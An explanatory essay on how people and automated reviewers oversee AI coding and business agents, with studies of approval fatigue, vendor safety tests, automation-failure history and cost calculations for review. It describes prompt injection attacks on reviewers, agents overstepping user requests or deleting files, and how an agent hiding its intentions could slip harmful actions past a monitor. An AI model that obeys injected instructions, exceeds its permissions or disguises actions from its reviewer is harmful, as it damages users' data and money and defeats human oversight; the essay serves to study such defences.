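The testers' situation probably explains part of their poor result. They were working in a test environment, so destroying a database would not have harmed them, and they had a reason to finish the session. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. I trust the fall from 17% to 5% more than the absolute figures, because every tester had the same low stakes. However, the experiment can't show how quickly a developer's attention fades when her own shop is at risk.

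The 89% is also hard to interpret without the rate of wrongly blocked safe commands, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't give that rate for this experiment, but it reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one denial in about 10% of sessions, which suggests that the reviewer doesn't interrupt constantly.

An automated reviewer also changes how much an agent does, because the agent can run longer unattended. In the experiment, people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode for both kinds of review to let through the same number. The real increase is probably much smaller. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes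 submitted for merging).

### Turning the checks off

Many users had stopped reviewing prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass permissions mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. In all, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

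OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of Codex with its safety checks off.

Users who escalate in this way aren't necessarily indifferent to risk. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. Earlier usage data cited in the study suggests that experience also makes people more likely to interrupt an agent they have set to run automatically.

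*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. The study covers only reports of harm, so it cannot show how often agents run unchecked without trouble.

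Anthropic saw this behaviour as an argument for changing the default. A developer who dislikes prompts can now choose auto mode, which has some checks, instead of a mode with almost none. At launch, command-line users had to enable auto mode, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

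Sessions that a program starts, with no user present, still begin in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. Users who had already chosen another default keep it, though Anthropic may ask them once whether to switch.

OpenAI was more cautious with its customers. As of May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless they chose the automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a different set-up for its own staff, with the reviewer switched on and full access forbidden.

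### Weighing the vendors' safety tests

Anthropic built and tested auto mode before announcing it as the default, so its evidence deserves more scrutiny than a neutral laboratory's would. Alongside the tester experiment, it examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those handled manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. If the safety system flags auto mode sessions more readily for harmless reasons, auto mode would also look safer than it is.

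Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Deliberate attempts to deceive it can therefore still succeed, but these attacks were more malicious than ordinary use, so the figure doesn't predict how often the reviewer fails in daily work.

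Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in material agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer. But even in bypass mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Most of the protection in this test came from the Claude models themselves, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode's reviewer adds. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer the week before Anthropic published the comparison.

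OpenAI's tests resemble Anthropic's. Its reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, such as by moving data it shouldn't, and 99.3% of the main prompt injection attacks. Trębacz and colleagues also report that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they caution against treating it as a guarantee.

### What independent researchers found

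Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much weaker results for auto mode in *Shall We Approve?*. They gave a coding agent 682 tasks in which a normal request could lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% with no approval step to 14.8%. In a second set of tasks, where they hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, auto mode reduced the share only from 71.6% to 62.7%.

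These results depend partly on the set-up. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a third company's model as the agent, so they did not test the combination Anthropic sells. They also ran each task only once and were proposing a rival system.

The more important difference is that Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, while Wu, Chen and colleagues mostly used commands that looked ordinary. One of their examples is `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, however, somebody has changed the build file so that the command also deletes the source code. Neither an automated reviewer nor a person can detect this by reading only the command.

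An alternative called Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changes, and shows the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the earlier copy. Harmful outcomes fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. A reviewer using the same model blocked 61.8% of harmless commands made to look identical to the dangerous ones when it had no report, and 1.0% when it had one. Caper can't take back an email or a payment, so it cuts the network while it tests a command. A malicious program might also behave well until the test is over.

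*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with people outside the software industry, in which human reviewers did far better than in Anthropic's results. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that overstepped.

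Several differences could explain the gap with Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the money, data or recipient involved, and most people can judge a lounge pass more easily than a shell command. The session was too short for the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which regularly reminded participants to be suspicious.

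Yan's second group had help from a model, which allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The model couldn't block actions itself, and participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport, which counted as overreach only because the task hadn't mentioned a call.

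### Fewer decisions and more trust in the developer

The 39% rejection rate for plans and the fall in attention over Anthropic's sessions suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. But fewer prompts alone do not seem to be enough. Yan's third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

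The rules were supposed to settle decisions in advance, but participants set 114 of 140 to "ask". When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40.3% among participants who reviewed each action individually. Some of this difference is a selection effect, since anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. Setting a rule may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Gartner similarly warned in May that approval fatigue can create a false sense of safety, according to IT-Online.

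What the prompt shows probably matters at least as much as how often it appears. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve sensitive actions, such as privileged commands or access to customer data, without close review. Reading code carefully in general made no significant difference. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

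The shop's clerk likewise needs to see the customer's email beside the proposed refund. She will probably also review each request more carefully if she gets 19 a day rather than 400.

A person approving an agent's plan can miss harmful steps, and an automated reviewer can catch some of them. The developer might approve a sensible plan to rebuild the checkout without knowing that one of its commands would delete the source code. She can judge whether the agent is solving the right problem, while the reviewer checks the individual steps. Neither can spot a harm that appears only when a command runs, unless the system tests the command first, as Caper does.

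With an automated reviewer, the user also relies on the judgment of the company that built it. Under manual approval, the shop's developer decides what is risky. In auto mode, Anthropic decides through its default rules, unless she changes them. For example, these rules block production deployments but allow the agent to push code to the project's main branch. If the shop's website updates whenever that branch changes, the agent might publish its fix without the approval the shop requires. If she knows about this risk, she can prevent it with a rule that forces a prompt before every push.

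The companies let customers inspect and adjust the rules. Claude Code can print its full list, and administrators can add services they trust. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets large customers replace part of it. Few people who approve prompts without reading them are likely to read the list or the policy. A company that sells an agent has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, though it also has a strong interest in avoiding disasters. A flaw in a reviewer affects every customer who relies on it, just as a flaw in an agent affects every copy.

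Trębacz and colleagues also note a limitation that better rules won't remove. Their reviewer judges an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. They want other monitoring alongside it, including checks on the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

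## Is partial autonomy more dangerous than full autonomy or none?

Most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, even though their approval was the last check before it ran. Engineers have worried for decades that having a machine do the work and a person step in when it fails could be worse than leaving the work to the person or building a machine that needs no backup.

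The claim that partial autonomy is more dangerous than full autonomy or none makes two comparisons. If a machine gets a share *f* of its cases wrong and the person supervising it catches a share *c* of those errors, then a share *f*(1 − *c*) of all cases end in an uncaught error. Assuming all errors are equally harmful, partial autonomy is more dangerous than none when this share exceeds the person's own error rate without the machine, and more dangerous than full autonomy when it exceeds the error rate of a machine built to work alone.

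Partial autonomy can become more dangerous as the agent improves, because the person checking its work may start to miss so many of the remaining errors that more get through overall. Suppose an online shop's refund agent errs once in 100 cases, and a clerk who is used to finding mistakes catches 90% of them. One wrong refund in 1,000 gets through. After an upgrade, the agent errs once in 500 cases, but the clerk sees so few mistakes that she catches only 20%. Now 1.6 wrong refunds in 1,000 get through.

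Removing the clerk would not help, because all of the agent's errors would then get through. Full autonomy is safer than partial autonomy only if the agent working alone is much better than the one that relied on a person, or if the person was adding mistakes of her own.

### Why people make poor backups

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why *c* might fall. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about factories and power plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed.

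Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but she observed that people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can regain control.

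Taking over is harder still. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, but after a long spell of monitoring may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to an alarm has had no such preparation. A takeover also demands more skill than normal running, because it usually means something unusual has gone wrong.

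Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested part of this explanation. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helped with the decisions, and then made the program fail. People with poorer situation awareness (a weaker grasp of what was happening) took longer to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working through the problem to passively receiving answers. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

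### What 18 experiments found

The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments is the broadest test of these ideas, though Jamieson and Skraaning criticised it for relying on students. The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
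| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The fall in workload was weak, and in two experiments people reported more work with more automation.

The biggest losses came when automation chose the action as well as analysing the information. In the six experiments that compared designs with and without this added step, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

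These findings don't show that risk peaks at intermediate levels of autonomy. On average, performance after a failure kept getting worse as automation increased, and there was no level below which automation had no downside. The experiments also kept a person as the backup at every level, so even their most automated designs were unlike a driverless taxi.

Some researchers even recommended intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Endsley and Kaber (1999) studied this approach in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with this division of work than with full automation.

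The disagreement is partly about what "middle" means. In the pilots' case, the person still made the most important decision. In a car with a Level 2 or Level 3 feature, the system makes the moment-to-moment decisions and the driver watches or waits. If the middle is more dangerous, that probably applies much more to the driver's arrangement than to the pilots'.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her.

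According to the full NTSB report, which draws on the car's data, the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm and to let the employee take control, but it did not alert the employee during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the employee turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before.

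The employee had been streaming a video and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond.

Uber had also weakened the other protections. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to avoid radar interference. When researchers recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the footage from the cabin cameras.

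Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, disputes the finding on the probable cause. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that 72 routine runs of the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so the investigators should not have singled out the employee. She did choose to stream a video, which is a worse lapse than letting her mind wander. But Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that a more conscientious employee would also have missed things on a route like this, and Uber's design left almost no margin for such lapses.

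When Uber resumed testing, it restored the second operator and the factory braking. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Tesla's Autopilot

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a similar weakness in Autopilot, a feature of the cars Tesla sells to the public. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 that were unrelated or lacked enough data. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes drivers had at least five seconds to react and did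 not brake or steer away.

In another 111 crashes, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. In the remaining 145, cars ran off wet or otherwise slippery roads. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between a system that did much of the driving and weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

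The crash counts alone cannot show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they don't include how many miles people drove with it or how many crashes they would have had without it.

More recent investigations concern whether drivers get a warning at all. NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), failed to alert drivers quickly when fog or other poor conditions stopped its cameras from detecting hazards. The inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars (Associated Press, *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026). A separate investigation covers reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road, and regulators say many of the drivers involved in accidents had no warning (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, 2026). In these cases,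 a driver who waited for a warning before taking over would have been too late.

### Comparing crash rates

Crash records give a better comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared police-reported crash rates in 17 states for Nissan and BMW cars with and without Level 2 features. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without them, and Rogues that also had Nissan's Level 2 system had 62% fewer.

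The extra reduction was probably not due to the Level 2 system. It was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The differences were greatest in the dark, and Rogues with the system were also more likely to have better headlights. *Convenience or safety system?* found "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. It also found no clear increase in crashes, although the researchers could not tell whether the system was on when the crashes happened.

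These are the main results that Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, a 2026 overview for IIHS, and the 2024 studies report:

| Technology | Who must deal with a hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Driver | 27% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Collision warning and automatic braking | Driver, with the car as backup | About 50% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Level 2 added to such aids | Driver | No reliable further reduction |
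| Waymo's driverless taxis | The system | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes |

The first two rows compare cars that have the technology with the same models without it. The last row compares Waymo's taxis with human drivers in the same cities and years.

At Level 2, the machine drives while the person waits for a rare emergency, and this division of roles causes trouble. Automatic braking reverses the roles, which suits the machine because it doesn't get bored. Still, the crash data suggest that Level 2 is roughly as safe as a person driving with the same safety aids, so they don't support the claim that partial autonomy is worse than none.

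The comparison with full autonomy seems to support the claim more, but it has limits. Waymo's taxis are professionally run and operate only in chosen areas, while the human average presumably includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo also voluntarily publishes the mileage needed for the calculation, so the result may not apply to other companies' driverless cars. A fair test would compare Waymo with attentive and inattentive Level 2 drivers on the same streets.

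Better design can make partial autonomy safer. Mueller reports that some ways of regaining a driver's attention work better than others. She also reports that some carmakers keep drivers involved by letting them make small steering corrections without switching the system off. But she cites studies in which drivers saw a hazard and still did not intervene because they trusted the car. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not detect this problem. The evidence on attention is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not.

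### The case for skipping the middle

A carmaker can approach full autonomy by automating more and more of the driving everywhere while the driver supervises, or by automating all of the driving in a small area and then enlarging the area. The second route avoids asking customers to supervise a system that works well enough for them to get bored but still needs supervision. Waymo's driverless taxi service, which opened in the Phoenix area in October 2020, takes this route, so its passengers don't have to monitor the driving.

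A company that never sells partial autonomy to customers still has to go through it during development, when its software is nearly good enough to drive alone. Uber was also developing self-driving cars, and the woman in Tempe died while a paid employee was supervising one. But a company can train its employees, limit their hours and monitor them more closely than a carmaker can its customers.

Full autonomy also removes the chance for a person to step in. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot brake if the software makes a mistake (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)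 lists four reports and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether the allegation is correct. If it is, the cause could be a fault shared by every car in the fleet. Mueller warns that a driverless car's safety depends on whether its makers put avoiding crashes ahead of customers' preferences, such as arriving sooner.

### Taking over from a software agent

Software agents can usually stop more easily than cars can. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and the refund agent can usually do this. If it cannot make sense of a complaint on Friday night, it can leave the case until Monday, and the clerk can take 20 minutes to read the history before deciding. She never has to react within a second, as the safety driver in Tempe did, so much office work lacks the most dangerous feature of partial autonomy in cars.

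Stopping only helps if something makes the agent stop, and many harmful errors look like normal progress to the agent making them. A person watching may not have time to catch them either. If the agent processes its 400 daily refunds in ten minutes, it completes one every 1.5 seconds, which gives a clerk about half a second longer for each than the Uber employee had after she looked up. Bainbridge concluded that when a plant computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check each decision in real time, and an operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The shop has an easier option than most plants because it can hold every payment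 for an hour before releasing it.

There is much less evidence on what happens after a person takes over from an agent. The experiments by Anthropic and Yan tested whether people would approve single actions, not whether a developer could finish a half-completed repair after the agent had gone wrong, which would be the closest equivalent to Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor agents in office jobs, but only by analogy. The analogy seems sound for knowledge and skill, since a developer who has not touched the checkout code for a year will struggle to repair it however long the agent waits for her.

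Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The shop could similarly have the clerk work out two of the 19 refunds she approves each day before she sees the agent's figure. She would stay in practice, and any disagreement would give the shop a reason to check the agent. The shop will be most tempted to drop the exercise once the agent rarely makes mistakes, but by then the clerk will have few other chances to practise.

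## How much autonomy should a particular task get?

How well people serve as backups depends on the task, so the online shop has to decide for each task whether it is worth a clerk's attention. Most published frameworks take into account how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, how easily somebody can check the result, and whether the agent reads material from people the shop doesn't trust. A short calculation can combine the first three factors. Untrusted material mainly makes that calculation less reliable.

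### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the shop has an agent that reorders stock. It gets an order wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong order costs *L* on average in unwanted goods and freight. A clerk can review each order before it goes out, at a cost of *c*, and she catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. Without a review, the expected loss per order is *p* × *L*. With one, the shop pays *c* and still loses (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* on the mistakes she misses. The review therefore pays when

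*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.5%, *L* is $500 and *c* is $0.50, the cost of one minute at $30 an hour. In 1,000 orders the agent makes five mistakes, which cost $2,500 in total. The table uses the two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, 13.6% for the paid testers and 89% for auto mode.

| Review of 1,000 orders | Loss from missed mistakes | Cost of reviewing | Total |
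|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Catches 13.6% | $2,160 | $500 | $2,660 |
| Catches 89% | $275 | $500 | $775 |

The weaker reviewer spends 50 cents to prevent 34 cents of loss, so the shop would do better with no review. The stronger one prevents about $2.23 of loss for the same 50 cents. The break-even catch rate is *c* / (*p* × *L*), which is 20% here. Both catch rates come from shell commands, and a clerk who knows the stock might do far better than 13.6%.

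The rule assumes that the shop knows *p*, *L* and *d*, that mistakes are independent, that the shop bears the whole loss, and that the reviewer never rejects a good order. If the reviewer instead blocks a share *f* of good orders, at a cost of *b* each in delay, review saves money when *d* × *p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*. If *b* is $10, the 89% reviewer stops saving money once it blocks about 17% of good orders.

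A company can measure most of these quantities. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, asks teams to record error rates, review times and false acceptances, which correspond to *p*, *c* and 1 − *d*, and to schedule review hours as planned work. The shop will only learn about false acceptances that somebody discovers later, so it could also add a few deliberately wrong orders to the clerk's queue and count how many she catches. An agent's confidence might help estimate *p* for a particular order, if it is reliable.

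The rule compares reviewing with not reviewing, so it doesn't settle whether to use an agent at all. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind point out that monitoring an agent on high-consequence tasks can cost so much that a human worker is cheaper. They also describe a "complexity floor", below which tasks are so short, predictable and unimportant that negotiating and verifying the work would cost more than the work is worth.

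### Making mistakes cheaper and easier to catch

Being able to undo a mistake lowers *L*, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the supplier cancels any order within a day for a $10 fee, and the shop notices 90% of wrong orders in that time. The average mistake now costs $59 instead of $500, and the expected loss per order is about 30 cents, so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth 50 cents. If the shop notices only half the mistakes in time, the average cost rises to $255, and the 89% reviewer is worth paying for again.

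Designers can often make an agent's actions reversible. An agent can disable a customer's account instead of deleting it, or draft an email instead of sending it. Anthropic included reversibility in the scale it used to grade harm in real coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 because the user could fully undo it, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

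Making the agent's work easier to check raises *d* and usually lowers *c*. If the clerk's screen shows last month's sales beside each proposed quantity, she might need 15 seconds for a review instead of a minute. Each review would then cost 12.5 cents, and she would have to catch only 5% of mistakes to justify it.

Some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to check. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until every part has a result that someone or something can verify. For example, a shop can't verify in October that it has restocked correctly for Christmas, but it can split the job into a sales forecast, a list of quantities and the orders themselves. A clerk or a simple program can compare the orders with the list. The forecast remains a matter of judgement, so the shop's most experienced person should spend their time on it. Splitting the task doesn't improve the forecast,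 but it shows which part nobody has really checked.

Untrusted input changes what *p* means. If the agent reads emails from suppliers, a fraudster can write one that tells it to order 5,000 phone cases from a company he owns. He can choose the busiest day and the largest order, and try again if he fails. On a benchmark cited in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this kind of attack, called prompt injection, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts in which the attackers could adapt, the success rate was 5% to 6%. An error rate measured on honest emails doesn't include this risk, so an agent that reads outsiders' text should have less freedom to spend, send or delete than the same agent working only from the shop's own records.

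### Where the rule breaks

The calculation fails for rare catastrophes because nobody can measure *p*. If one order in a million brought in faulty chargers that start fires, at a cost of $10 million, the expected loss would be $10 per order, and a review would be justified under the rule. But the shop doesn't know that the rate is one in a million. If it has placed 100,000 orders without a fire, a standard statistical estimate shows only that the rate is probably below about three in 100,000, so the expected loss could be anything from almost nothing to about $300 per order. An average is also the wrong guide to a loss that would close the shop, because the shop wouldn't survive to benefit from the savings on its other orders.

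For such cases it makes more sense to remove the agent's ability to cause the loss, or to require a check regardless of the calculated result. Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", verification steps that nobody can skip to save time, for classes of work such as financial transactions and health data.

Correlated errors don't change the average loss, but they do change what the shop should do about errors. Suppose the shop places 100 orders a day. If the agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, independently of one another, the shop loses $500 about every other day. Now suppose the agent makes no errors on 199 days out of 200, but on the remaining day a faulty update makes every order wrong. The average loss is still $250 a day, but the shop loses $50,000 in one day.

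The clerk doesn't need to review every order in that case. If she checks the first ten each morning, for $5, even a 13.6% catch rate gives her a 77% chance of spotting at least one mistake on the bad day, provided her chances are independent from one order to the next. She can then stop the other 90. This saves about $170 a day on average, so a reviewer who wasn't worth paying when errors were scattered is well worth paying when they are correlated. An automated reviewer built on the same model might share the fault and miss every mistake on the bad day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on a few models creates this kind of single point of failure.

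The rule also fails when mistakes harm outsiders, because *L* includes only what the shop pays. Suppose a wrong order costs the shop $500 and its customers another $4,500 that nobody refunds. The 13.6% reviewer then prevents $3.40 of total harm for 50 cents, but a shop that counts only its own $500 will skip the review. Tomašev and colleagues note that competition adds to the pressure to skip reviews, because an agent that skips expensive checks can undercut one that doesn't. They see this as a reason for rules to set minimum safety requirements.

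A company may also keep a review that the calculation doesn't justify, because the clerk who clicked "approve" can take the blame. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is put in a process to take the liability but has no real control over the outcome. If the shop's own tests show that its clerk catches one mistake in seven, it should improve her screen or take her out of the process, and take responsibility for the orders itself.

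### Procedures for choosing a level

Few organisations will have good numbers for every task, and the published procedures mostly use categories instead. One method, designed for security teams, sets autonomy by the kind of action. The table applies its five kinds of action to the stock agent.

| Kind of action | Why it needs its own setting | A sensible setting for the stock agent |
|---|---|---|
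| Read | Changes nothing, but can expose private data | Acts alone, without access to customers' names |
| Write | The agent can usually put things back | Acts alone on draft orders |
| Send | Nobody can unsend a message | A clerk approves messages to new suppliers |
| Spend | Money can go before anyone looks | Acts alone up to $1,000 an order |
| Delete | The loss may be permanent | A clerk approves each deletion |

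A manager could fill this in within an hour, and most of the settings correspond to permissions that software already has. But the categories are coarse, so the shop has to add the amount to distinguish a $50 order from a $50,000 one. Combinations of permissions also matter. An agent that reads customer records and another that emails suppliers may each be harmless, but a single agent that does both and also reads emails from strangers could leak the records.

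Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil rate a whole system instead. Their data-repair agent could run at A4, but they hold it at A3, the supervised level. They give it some freedom because staff can check its output against an independent record, each specialised agent in the system reasons for only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. But an unsupervised repair job could damage data unnoticed or use a great deal of computing power, so a supervisor approves the consequential jobs, software limits how many times the agents can loop, and a tamper-proof log records what they do.

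These reasons closely match the terms of the inequality, because checkable output raises *d*, reversible repairs lower *L*, and silent damage raises *L*. But Zheng and colleagues don't calculate anything. They say the same system could run at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and that the company could move it between the two levels as its tools for undoing mistakes improve. The choice depends on how much the company is prepared to take responsibility for. Because their flowchart relies on each company's own risk assessment, two companies could follow it faithfully and reach different levels.

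Tomašev and colleagues start from 11 characteristics of the task, including criticality, uncertainty, duration, verifiability, reversibility and how much sensitive background it requires. In their framework, an agent gets standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, it gets permissions only when it needs them, with a person's approval where appropriate, and they expire with the task. An agent that hands part of its work to another passes on only the access that part requires. After a failure, the system can reassign a reversible task automatically, but has to stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

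Under this framework, the shop's stock agent would have standing permission to place ordinary orders that it can cancel, and would need a single-use permission for a non-refundable order of Christmas goods. The framework is a proposal, and its certificates, contracts and reputation scores are far more than one shop needs. But it offers a useful way to reduce approval fatigue, by letting low-risk work pass without interruption and requiring more effort from the reviewer, such as a written reason, only when the stakes or the uncertainty rise.

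### The operating envelope

The shop has to keep the agent within whatever level it chooses. The operating envelope is the set of limits on an agent's tools, data, spending, running time and network access that are enforced by technical means rather than by a line in the agent's instructions. Here is a possible envelope for the stock agent.

| Limit | Setting | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Can place and cancel orders, but cannot change bank details | Permissions in the ordering system |
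| Data | Sales and stock records only | A database account that cannot open anything else |
| Spending | $1,000 an order, and a pause after every 20 orders | The ordering system |
| Running time | One hour | A timer outside the agent |
| Network | Approved suppliers' ordering systems | A filter on outgoing connections |

The envelope also needs a defined stop, like the fallback in a driving system or the fallback states in the shipping code. When the agent reaches a limit, it should finish or cancel the current order, save the rest of the list and notify the clerk, and its login should stop working until she renews it. On the day of the faulty update, the pause after 20 orders reduces the shop's loss from $50,000 to about $10,000 if the clerk compares each batch with a normal day's orders and notices the problem.

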